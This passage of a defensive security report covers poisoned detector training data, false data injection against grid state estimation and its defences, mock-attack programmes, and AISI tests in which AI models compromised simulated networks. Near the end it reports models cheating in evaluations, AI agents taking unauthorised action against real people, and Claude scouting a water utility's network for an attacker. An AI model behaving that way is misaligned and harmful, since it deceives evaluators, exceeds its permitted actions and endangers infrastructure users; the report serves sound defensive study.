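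| Simple autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The sequence autoencoder had the best score on clean data, but its score halved when 1% of the training data was contaminated. At the same level, the score of the nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far a new reading is from similar ones in the training data, fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. Once the training data contain a reading from an attack, a later reading like it no longer looks unusual. The score of principal component analysis, which summarises all the readings with a few combinations of them, hardly changed, because a few odd readings barely affect the summary.

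The tests probably exaggerate the damage to the nearest-neighbour detector. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, second by second, so the attack readings they added to the training data often came from the same attacks as the test readings, perhaps a second apart. The next attack on a real plant is unlikely to match an old one so closely, unless the same intruder repeats it. The researchers also tested the detectors on only one data set and tuned some far more than others.

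Contaminated training data did not worsen the isolation forest's performance, but the detector missed 42% of the attack readings even after training on clean data, compared with 20% for the sequence autoencoder. Principal component analysis missed 31% and trained in about 1.5 seconds, while the sequence autoencoder took more than two minutes. Ozbek and colleagues think that principal component analysis and a version of the support vector machine offered the best balance in their tests. A plant that is confident its training data is clean might reasonably prefer the sequence autoencoder.

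Adding random noise to some of the normal readings had little effect on any detector, though the team tried only one noise level. Accidental sensor noise in old records is therefore probably a smaller problem than an unlabelled attack.

Ozbek and colleagues used clean data to set the thresholds. A plant that overlooks an attack in its training records may well overlook it in the records it uses to set the threshold, so the losses could be larger in practice. Operators can reduce the risk by comparing the training period with maintenance logs and by keeping a protected copy of data that an engineer has checked. Before replacing the old detector with a retrained one, they can also run both on a saved set of staged attacks. If the new detector misses attacks that the old one caught, the new training data need to be checked again.

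## False measurements in power-grid control rooms

Grid control rooms, like SWaT's rule checker, test readings without machine learning. They check whether the readings fit the equations of electricity. This works well against broken meters, but an attacker who knows the equations can choose false readings that satisfy them.

### How a control room works out the state of a grid

A transmission grid consists of nodes, such as substations, joined by lines. Engineers describe its condition largely by the *voltage angle* at each node, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference node. In a simplified model, the power on a line equals the difference in angle between its ends divided by the line's *reactance*, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. Most meters record power, so software infers the angles from their readings,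 a process called *state estimation*. Operators use the result to judge, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of a generator.

The simplified model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of unknown angles and *e* the meters' errors. *H* is a table of numbers giving the effect of each angle on each reading, and it depends on which lines are in service and on their reactances. A grid has many more meters than unknowns. One standard test model with 300 nodes has 1,122 readings for about 300 angles, so the readings have to agree with one another. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits them best, giving accurate meters more weight. The *residual* is the gap between the measured values and the estimated ones, *z* − *Hx̂*. The software combines the gaps into one number (the square root of the sum of their squares) and raises an alarm if it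 passes a threshold.

In the smallest useful example, three equally accurate meters measure one quantity whose true value is 10. The best estimate is then their average.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12, 10, 10 | 10.67 | 1.63 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 12, 12, 10 | 11.33 | 1.63 |

If each meter's error is typically about 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 gives a false alarm in about 1% of checks. A single bad meter that reads 12 is therefore easy to detect. Three meters that all read 12 raise no alarm, even though the resulting estimate is further from the true value.

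### False readings that agree with one another

The third row works on a grid of any size, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed. Suppose a forger wants to shift the estimated angles by some chosen amounts *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. The control room receives

*Hx* + *Hc* + *e* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*.

The falsified readings are the ones the meters would send, errors included, if the grid were in state *x* + *c*. The estimate moves by *c* and the residual does not change. If the three meters' unaltered readings are 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, the residual is 0.14, and adding 2 to each leaves it at 0.14. Lowering the threshold can't help, because it would flag unaltered readings as often as falsified ones.

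Engineers had already developed methods for handling several bad readings that support one another, but those methods also used the residual to detect errors, so they failed in the same way.

Data forged with the simplified model may look wrong to a control room that uses the full equations, because the model is only an approximation. A forger who knows the full equations can avoid this problem. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 14-node grid with the full equations and a forger who knew them. The forger shifted one angle by 4 degrees without raising an alarm, and the test statistic averaged 43.6 with and without the false data.

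### What a forger has to know and reach

In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the idea on five standard models, four of which represent parts of an American grid in the early 1960s. In every model, four well-chosen meters could introduce some undetectable error, because most nodes connect to only a few others. Shifting one particular angle without changing the rest typically took about ten meters, and always fewer than 40. A forger who couldn't choose the meters needed far more. Controlling a random 30% gave about a 60% chance of success on the 300-node model and about 10% on the 118-node one.

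Tampering with even ten meters is hard because many are in guarded substations and the forger has to alter all the necessary readings together. Breaking into one computer that stores the readings could replace many of these intrusions.

The forger also has to know *H*. Maintenance and equipment failures often change a grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Later work shows the limits of this protection. *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) showed on the 14-node model that knowing one section of the grid can be enough. According to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024), an outsider can learn what is needed by watching the measurements over time. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also considers forgers who work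 from recorded data without knowing the lines' properties. It proposes that detectors use the network's known layout, since a detector that learns only from the same measurements as the forger has no advantage over the forger.

Hoque and colleagues found that a half-informed forger was the easiest to detect, because the false data were large but inconsistent with one another. A forger who relied on the simplified model began to escape the full-equation test only after learning somewhere between half and all of the layout. This is compatible with Margossian and colleagues' result, since complete knowledge of one section is probably more useful than patchy knowledge of the whole grid.

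### Which meters to protect

If the operator protects the third meter in the small example, the forger can produce only 12, 12, 10, and the residual rises to 1.63. But the protected meter now has the largest gap. A common way of cleaning data is to discard the reading with the largest gap and estimate again, which would leave the two forged readings of 12 in perfect agreement. The software must therefore identify the protected meters and give their readings priority.

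A small forgery could still go undetected among ordinary errors. With the threshold at 0.3 and the third meter protected, the forger could move the estimate by about 0.25. In 2011, Liu and colleagues proved more generally that once perfectly consistent false data are impossible, the error a forger can cause has a fixed upper limit.

To rule out these forgeries, the grid operator must protect at least as many meters as there are unknown angles. A forger can't change a protected reading, so the part of *Hc* that belongs to that meter must be zero, which gives one equation that *c* must satisfy. With fewer equations than angles, some nonzero *c* satisfies them all, and the forger can use it. With as many independent equations as angles, only *c* = 0 satisfies them. The small example has one unknown, so one protected meter is enough. The 300-node model needs about 300, or 27% of its meters. *Detecting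 False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set, known as *basic measurements*, is both necessary and sufficient.

Which meters are protected matters as well as how many. *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Deng, Xiao and Lu, 2015) uses an example with five nodes, four unknown angles and six meters. Four of the meters record the flow on lines that join all five nodes in a chain, and two record the net power at a node. Shifting a single angle means altering between two and four readings, at least one of them from a net-power meter. Protecting just the two net-power meters would therefore block every change to a single angle, but a forger who shifts several angles at once can make the effects cancel at both meters. Protecting the four flow meters blocks every change to the angles, because each meter fixes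 the difference between two neighbouring angles and the chain connects every node to the reference node.

Deng and colleagues object that no meter is completely protected. They assume instead that protecting a meter makes it more expensive to forge, and look for the smallest budget that makes every voltage angle too expensive to attack. This is more realistic, but they consider only attacks that change one angle at a time, and they acknowledge that changing several together might cost less.

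Another option is a *phasor measurement unit*, a sensor that directly measures the voltage angle, one of the control room's unknowns, and stamps the reading with the time from a shared clock. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast methods for choosing where to put secure units and which ordinary meters to protect. The clock needs protection too. One cycle of a 50-hertz grid takes 20 milliseconds, so a timing error of 56 microseconds shifts the measured angle by about one degree. The units also need a route to the control room that the forger can't alter.

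The main objection to these defenses is cost. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, point to the high capital cost of upgrades such as encryption. Protecting part of a basic set still makes forgery harder, but the guarantee holds only when every meter in the set is protected.

### Changing the grid

An operator can also make the forger's copy of *H* wrong by occasionally changing the reactance of some lines, with devices normally used to steer power. Researchers call this *moving target defence*.

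Suppose lines A and B connect the same two stations and carry 100 and 50 megawatts (the numbers are invented). A forger who wants the voltage angle between the stations to look 20% larger adds 20 to A's reading and 10 to B's, giving 120 and 60. Now the operator raises B's reactance by a quarter. If the angle stays the same, B carries 40. The forger, still using the old model, adds the same amounts and produces readings of 120 and 50. The new model expects 48 on B when A carries 120, so the forged readings no longer match it.

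That gap is so small that if each meter is typically off by 1 megawatt and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of checks, the test would detect this forgery only about one time in four. Raising B's reactance by half would increase that to about seven times in ten. Raising both lines' reactances by a quarter would not help, because B should still carry half as much as A, and both the true readings (80 and 40) and the forged ones (100 and 50) would fit that ratio.

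Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found that random changes to line reactance do not guarantee detection of false measurements. They worked out how to choose changes that do, but found that these can noticeably raise the cost of running the grid. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) reports that the devices used to make these changes can typically alter a line's reactance by at most 20% to 50%.

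The number of lines fitted with devices also limits the defense. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) cites a 48-node model with devices on five of its 65 lines, where the changes could expose only 10.6% of attacks. The devices are also used to reduce power losses. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an earlier test on the 14-node model in which adjusting five lines cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts. A setting chosen to expose attacks may lose some of that saving.

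The operator has to change the settings faster than an outsider can learn them. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, cite an earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be practical. They also point out that the usual software chooses one best plan for each set of conditions, so similar days get similar plans, which an attacker could learn over time. Their generative model proposes many different plans that balance detection against running cost. On model grids with 118 and 300 nodes, it produced these plans about ten times faster than the older methods.

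The defence works only against outsiders. An intruder who can read the control room's current model gets the new settings with it.

### Learned detectors against a forger who adapts

A learned detector can sometimes catch forged readings that pass the residual test, because it can check whether the estimated state is one that ever occurs on the grid. Forged readings may agree perfectly with one another and still imply an unlikely pattern of demand.

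Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on equal numbers of normal and forged snapshots from a simulated 14-node grid. Its F1 score, averaged over the two kinds of snapshot, was 0.97. They then used a program to search for false data that satisfied the grid's equations and that the detector classified as normal. The score fell to 0.33, which is what a detector would get on a balanced test if it labeled every snapshot normal.

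When some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the forged snapshots. Adversarial training raised this to 53% but lowered the detector's score on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84.

Earlier results looked milder. In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Anthi, Williams and colleagues altered data from a small power-system testbed, and two classifiers lost 6 and 11 percentage points. A loss this small can mean that the attack was weak. On a different set of recordings, Hoque and colleagues found that alterations designed on another model lowered the score from 0.96 to about 0.80, roughly as much as random ones did. Alterations designed by querying the detector itself lowered it to 0.67.

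Using several detectors makes the forger's task harder. Chen and colleagues trained a pool of neural networks on different data and kept updating them, so a forgery had to fool models the forger had not seen. The pool reached up to 94.2% accuracy against false data designed to pass both the residual test and a neural network. Combining it with moderate changes to line reactances raised accuracy above 99% at little extra running cost. Changing the reactances alone required much larger and more expensive adjustments. These results come from simulations in which the forger did not have the current settings.

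What a detector reads can matter more than how clever it is. In another test on the 14-node grid, Hoque and colleagues trained one kind of detector on three sets of inputs, allowing false alarms on about 6% of normal data:

| What the detector read | Abnormal message traffic | Careless false readings | Consistent false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network messages | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
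| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The results in the last column are no better than chance. The simulated message traffic may have been easier to judge than real traffic, but recordings from real and virtual substations showed a similar pattern. A detector that used only message headers caught 87% of replayed messages but only 11% of altered values.

Tracking the estimates over time helps detect false measurements. A sudden jump in one angle stands out even if each snapshot is consistent on its own, so a forger would introduce the change slowly. On a 118-node model, a test for unexpected changes caught every shift of 0.1 degrees per estimate but only 14% of shifts of 0.02 degrees. A different test learned the combinations of angles that normal demand produces and measured how far each estimate was from them. It caught every attack at 0.05 degrees per estimate and 48% at 0.02.

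The 48% may be too pessimistic. Each trial lasted 40 estimates, so at 0.02 degrees per estimate the forger could have moved the angle by at most 0.8 degrees. Reaching 4 degrees would take 200 estimates, and because the test responds to the accumulated shift, it might catch a longer forgery more often. However, a forger could spread the change over many nodes so that it resembles an ordinary change in demand. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but have not tested a fully adaptive version of the attack. The test raised one false alarm in 90 normal runs, or about one every two and a half days at one estimate a minute, but a single alarm is too few to give a reliable rate.

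### Explanations that help both sides

Operators are more likely to trust an alarm if they can see the reason for it. *SHAP*, a widely used explanation method, divides a model's output among its inputs, showing how much each one pushed the result up or down.

Hoque and colleagues checked their own detector with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. On recorded data, the detector distinguished normal operation from five kinds of attack with a score of 0.96, and the two most influential inputs were the number and total size of network messages. Each kind of attack was recorded in a separate session, so the detector may have learned how busy the network was in each session. The researchers therefore treat the score as an upper bound. The score fell to 0.88 on average when they trained the detector on earlier data and tested it on later data.

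Explanations of a model's decisions can also help an attacker. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, found that they show which inputs the model depends on, so an attacker can do more damage with fewer changes. Turning that knowledge into realistic network traffic or sensor readings remained difficult, especially for attackers who couldn't see inside the model. The experiments covered network intrusion detectors and models that classify power disturbances, among others, but not state estimation. The finding should apply there too, because a forger also has to guess which readings matter to the detector.

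Sánchez Collado also tried a simple defence for a detector that relied heavily on a device address in the network messages. The defence changed that address at random for every connection. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, and the detector relied more on its other inputs. Against inputs crafted to fool it, however, accuracy was still only 13%. It makes more sense to limit who can see the detector's explanations than to hide them from operators, who need them to judge alarms.

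Explanations can also help in deciding what to protect. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses them to find vulnerable inputs to the software that chooses how to route power, and stresses that such an analysis must account for existing defences.

### Has it happened?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of consistent false data misleading state estimation in a working control room. The evidence for this kind of attack consists of proofs and simulations. Hoque and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid to show that a digital intrusion can cause large outages, but not as examples of this method. Stuxnet did forge readings, but it replayed them to the staff of a single plant.

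The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since a successful forgery raises no alarm. Forgeries are probably rare, though, because a forger needs an up-to-date model of the grid and control of many readings at once, and somebody with that much access can often do damage more simply. The intruder at the Polish wind and solar farms, for example, just disabled the controllers. Using false data to provoke a blackout also risks discovery, because experienced operators may notice something odd, and equipment that trips or overheats will not match the readings on the screen.

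Someone who wants money has more reason to forge readings. Deng and colleagues note that false estimates could also shift electricity prices. A forger who profits from that would want the grid to keep running normally, so there would be no outage to prompt anyone to look for altered readings.

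## Testing by mock attack

A mock attack tests sensors, software, staff and responders together. Testing a machine-learning detector on a model water plant, or camera software on recorded video, leaves out the person who has to decide whether to believe an alarm, and people on the Gaza border and at the smaller Polish heat plant misread the warning signs in front of them.

American regulators stage mock assaults on nuclear plants, and the US cyber-security agency CISA breaks into the networks of operators who ask it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has AI models attack simulated company networks, but nobody defends these networks, which limits what the tests can show about monitoring.

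### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

Since 1991, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has led *force-on-force* inspections, in which a mock commando team attacks a plant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required one at every plant every three years, Bangor Daily News (2026) reported.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how these mock attacks work. Inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and run tabletop drills on a mock-up of the plant. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they suspect, with help from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios, trying to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably badly damage the reactor core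 or drain coolant from the spent fuel pool. Electronic equipment simulates bullets and explosives. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second guard force plays the defenders.

The mock force imitates the *design-basis threat*, which defines the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attackers every plant must be able to stop. The exercise therefore measures readiness only for that threat. Israel's Southern Command had assumed a worst case of about 70 infiltrators, and it might have done well in a drill against that many.

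Each inspection normally includes two exercises. In 2025 the NRC held 33, at power plants and one nuclear fuel facility:

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the plan effectively | 2 |
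| Indeterminate | Something skewed the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

Eight exercises have been ineffective since 2018, never more than two in a year. The NRC rated each one a finding of "very low" security significance. That is a surprising label for a failed defence, and outsiders can't check the reasoning because the NRC keeps the details of each exercise in a non-public annex.

These results are little evidence of how well the sensors work, because an exercise is scored on the whole defence. Guards who spot the attackers by eye can win even if the fence sensors never raise an alarm. The NRC tracks the intrusion detection systems separately, but it measures how much of the time they are available, and a sensor that works all year can still miss somebody crawling under its beam.

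The NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. That is probably true of the fighting but less true of the hours before it, because the defenders are a separate force assembled for the drill and almost certainly know that an attack is coming. The NRC also cancelled two exercises in 2025 because of bad weather. This is sensible for the safety of people running in the dark with simulated weapons, but a real intruder might choose to attack in fog.

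### Who should run the drills?

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed cutting direct security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners approved an overhaul in April. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which the plants will lead the drills and the NRC will observe. The NRC told Congress that it plans to observe one exercise per inspection after the change.

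Running one exercise instead of two makes a weak defence easier to miss. If a plant's guards would fail one time in five, they would pass a single exercise 80% of the time and both of two independent exercises 64% of the time.

The argument over who leads is harder to settle. NRC (2026) defends the change by arguing that plants can put their own resources into writing scenarios while the commission keeps the power to review and approve them. Its report to Congress adds that the new design should help plants find their own deficiencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the inspections are meant to provide an independent check.

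A plant's staff know its weak points better than the NRC's inspectors do, so they could write a harder scenario if the plant wanted to learn. But the plant would also pay for any repairs the scenario showed to be necessary, which gives it a reason to propose an easier one. The inspectors' power of approval is a limited safeguard, because they can reject an easy scenario but can't approve a hard one that nobody proposed. The NRC already observes drills run by the operators of nuclear fuel facilities, and it still ran its own inspection at one of them in 2025. Keeping both plant-run drills and NRC inspections would cost more but would preserve an outside attacker.

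In June the NRC (2026) proposed wider changes to its security rules, intended to reduce the regulatory burden while still giving "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the proposal would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences.

### Break-ins by invitation

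CISA's red teams attack the computer networks of infrastructure operators that request a test. Only a few people at the operator know about the test, so the security staff have to notice the intruders during their normal work.

CISA's early public reports on its mock attacks describe two different failures. CISA (2023) found that a large infrastructure operator with a "mature" security posture never detected the attacking team, even when the team tried to provoke a response, though an extra login check kept it out of one sensitive system. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, November 2024) describes an operator that found early evidence of the intrusion but failed to act on it promptly. Better detection might have helped the first operator, but the second needed someone with the authority and confidence to act.

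CISA published a more useful comparison in August 2026, after testing two organisations at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agency's account. At a government organisation, CISA's team got into several workstations, then into sensitive business systems and cloud resources. It also read the security staff's email and saw them receive alerts about its activity and do nothing. CISA blamed poor communication between departments and thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe than the real ones. According to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, staff closed one real alert as false because nobody could work out who owned the server.

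In 1999 Axelsson guessed that staff would stop responding if only about 2% of alarms were real. Something close to this happened at the government organisation, although the false alarms may not fully explain it.

The other organisation was a water operator. Three of its employees clicked on a malicious link, and its security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The team tried again and failed. The operator's contacts then gave the team a computer with the access the team would have had if nobody had noticed the first break-in. From there the team got into business systems, cloud resources and finally a computer in the buffer zone between the office network and the plant's control systems. The security staff detected the team and isolated that computer.

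According to the headline of Starks's article, the water sector passed. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, stresses that the team took full control of both organisations' domains, the systems that manage users and computers across a network. Both descriptions are fair. The water operator's staff caught the initial break-in and the last step before the plant, but in between the team moved freely through the office network. The last step matters most to people who drink the water. Since the team got no further, the exercise could not test whether operators would have noticed a pump behaving oddly.

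Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, told IT Pro that the difference "had nothing to do with tools or maturity", because both organisations received similar alerts. CISA's account supports her point about the alerts. The water operator's staff knew what normal activity looked like, which depends more on patient work on the alarm rules than on a new product.

The sample is very small, and both organisations volunteered. CISA named neither and has published few such reports since 2023. The reports are useful for seeing how defences fail, but too few and too selective to be good evidence of how often that happens.

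In 2023 CISA also tested a federal agency without notice. It measured how long its team could remain undetected, then had the team try to be noticed. This is more informative than a pass or fail result. If an intruder has to become ten times as noisy before anybody reacts, the operator learns roughly how far its alarm threshold is from where it should be.

### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

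AISI, a government body, measures what AI models can do by themselves. Its experts build a simulated network, give the model a goal and leave it to work.

AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish an attack on another network that imitated industrial control systems. By May, a newer version had completed both attacks, according to AISI.

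AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger protections and no planted way in. The goal was administrative control of the research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs for three OpenAI models:

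| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network's computers ran automated protection software, which did not stop the models. But the network had no security staff, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. A run would have counted as a success even if it had set off an alarm every hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

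The faster model typically needed 15.4 hours, about 46 times as long as the water operator's staff took to isolate the slowest of their three computers. If the model had set off one recognisable alarm in the first few hours, a team that quick could have cut it off, but at the government organisation it would probably still have finished.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol and scored evasion separately. Success on hard tasks that involved finding flaws in real software and hardware rose from 17% to 39%, and in longer attack scenarios from 27% to 59%. The evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. It is encouraging for anyone who relies on monitoring that the newer model was much better at attacking but hardly better at evasion. The evidence is thin, though, because the evasion tasks were only part of a set of 22, and the next model may improve at evasion.

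Zero Energy also had a setup error, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. In the NRC's terms, the result is indeterminate on whether they could have got in from outside, but it still gives evidence of what they can do once inside. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated computers lacked one of the usual Windows protections and the most recent security updates. In some ways the simulated network may have been harder to attack than a real one, which usually has forgotten old machines and careless users. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

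AI attackers create problems that human red teams seldom do. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a model that exploits the test instead of the network gets credit for a skill it may not have. During one evaluation in 2026, AI agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. An electricity company that tested an AI attacker on its working network would risk far more than a laboratory does.

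### An AI-assisted attack on a real water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos describes its analysis of more than 350 of them in *AI in the Breach*.

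The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to explore it. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the plant's equipment, identified it as valuable without being told, and suggested trying to get through its login page. An automated attempt to guess the password failed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

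This account comes from the attacker's files, so it doesn't show whether anyone at the utility noticed. A large burst of failed logins is among the easiest events to catch with a simple rule, without machine learning. The attacker did not get past the password, so nobody had to depend on an alarm.

Dragos thinks that AI helped the attacker work faster and spot industrial targets, but provided no new way of attacking industrial equipment. It also says that it has not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. This is useful first-hand evidence against the more dramatic claims. But the intrusion ended in February, before any model had completed even AISI's small company network test, so the case is a weak guide to what an attacker could do in December. Dragos concludes that operators need to watch the traffic inside their control networks as well as keep intruders out.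 It sells products for this, but CISA's tests support the same conclusion.

### What testers should now assume about attackers

A test should now assume that anyone who gets into an operator's office network will soon look for the plant's control systems. Until recently, an operator could reasonably hope that most such intruders would not know what a pump controller was, but at Monterrey an AI model supplied that knowledge within hours.

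Testers should also assume that attacks are cheap and can run overnight. At the median cost in AISI's test, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000. An attack that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took 15.4 hours would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning, perhaps two days before anyone at a small water plant checked the screens. These figures come from one simulated network, and real networks will differ, but small utilities can no longer assume they are too unimportant to attack.

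Test results also go out of date faster. Between April and December 2026, results went from 3 successes in 10 on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a hardened one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and AISI found that recent ones matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or before as probably out of date. A red-team result from 2025 is probably out of date too, and a nuclear plant's three-year cycle looks long for the parts of its security that depend on software.

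Attackers can be detected. The water operator's staff stopped a professional red team twice, and AISI's results do not show that they would have failed against an AI model. A tester who assumes that attackers cannot be detected may work only on keeping them out and neglect finding them.

### What a good test needs

A good test has an adaptive attacker, a shift that doesn't know it is coming, and published figures for misses and false alarms. No programme yet combines all of these:

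| Programme | Attacker adapts | Staff unwarned | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear drills | Partly, within a fixed threat and planned scenarios | No | Number of failed exercises |
| CISA red teams | Yes | Mostly | What went wrong at a few unnamed organisations |
| AISI networks | Yes | No staff | Success rate of the attacker |

An adaptive attacker studies the site, changes plan when something fails, and comes back after the repairs. CISA's team did much of this at the water operator. The operator can limit the danger by agreeing in advance where the team must stop, such as at the buffer zone, and continuing the exercise on a testbed from there.

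AI attackers could repeat a mock attack more times than human teams can. If the staff responded in time to all twelve runs against a copy of the operator's network, the operator could say with 95% confidence that its staff catch at least 78% of such attacks. With only one run, that figure would be 5%. But the staff would be on their guard after the first run or two. Spreading the runs over several months and different shifts would help, as would mixing the alerts from each run into an ordinary day's alerts.

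Testing a shift without warning is easy for a computer intrusion but dangerous for a physical one, because armed guards could mistake people pretending to be terrorists for real attackers. A nuclear plant could still test the steps before an armed response without warning. For example, a supervisor could disconnect a camera or send the control room a harmless false reading, and the plant could time the response. Someone in charge has to know about the test so that staff still respond properly if a real emergency happens during it.

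Mock attacks should also take place outside office hours. A standard working week covers 40 of the 168 hours, so a team that attacks only in office hours leaves 76% of the week untested. Nahal Oz had about half its weekday strength on the morning of the attack, and the drone at Leipzig went unseen for a whole evening.

A published test report has to include both misses and false alarms, because an operator could cut its misses just by lowering every threshold and giving its staff far more alerts to handle. The report should give the number of mock attacks, how many staff caught, how long they took to catch them, and how many harmless alerts they handled in the same weeks.

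The usual objection to publishing mock attack results is that they help attackers. The NRC and CISA are right to withhold which fence or server failed for that reason, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold totals for a whole industry. If an industry report showed that staff at forty unnamed utilities missed 30% of mock intrusions (an invented figure), attackers wouldn't learn which utility to target, while each utility could see how it compares and its regulator could track whether the rate is falling.

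## Human oversight in official guidance and law

When CISA's red team broke into a government organisation's network, the security staff received alerts and did nothing. Official advice and law on AI in infrastructure nevertheless depend on people noticing when a system is wrong and stepping in. Decades of experiments suggest that people do this well in some conditions and badly in others, but the official texts contain little about what those conditions are.

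### Advice from seven countries

The main advice for operators is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued jointly in December 2025. It is voluntary, and four of its recommendations cover how to divide work between people and machines.

The agencies distinguish AI that only makes recommendations from AI that changes how equipment runs. Recommendations can go through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

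The agencies do not ask for a person to approve every action. Where AI rewrites the logic that runs equipment, they want "intervention points", which can be triggered by a safety limit, another sensor's reading or a change in the equipment's state. For example, a model might run the pumps that fill a reservoir and be allowed to vary the level between 3 and 5 metres. A separate float switch at 5.2 metres could stop the pumps and call an operator, who would otherwise not intervene.

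The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI automation or manual control, for instance when an AI model's performance falls too low. They advise this because models become less accurate as a plant changes, AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial sites, and adding it creates new ways for the whole system to fail.

Such a threshold is easy to apply to a model that forecasts water demand, since staff can compare each forecast with the day's actual demand. It is much harder to apply to an intrusion detector, because a site may have no real intrusions for years and the detector could stop working without any figure getting worse. The operator would have to stage harmless intrusions to check it. An intruder might also degrade the model on purpose to push the plant back to its older system, so that system has to be good enough on its own.

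CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and may miss dangers that the AI misses. Crews in Plymouth, Minnesota, needed manual skills in July 2026, when they ran the water system by hand.

**Language models.** The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and a language model can produce a plausible but false answer.

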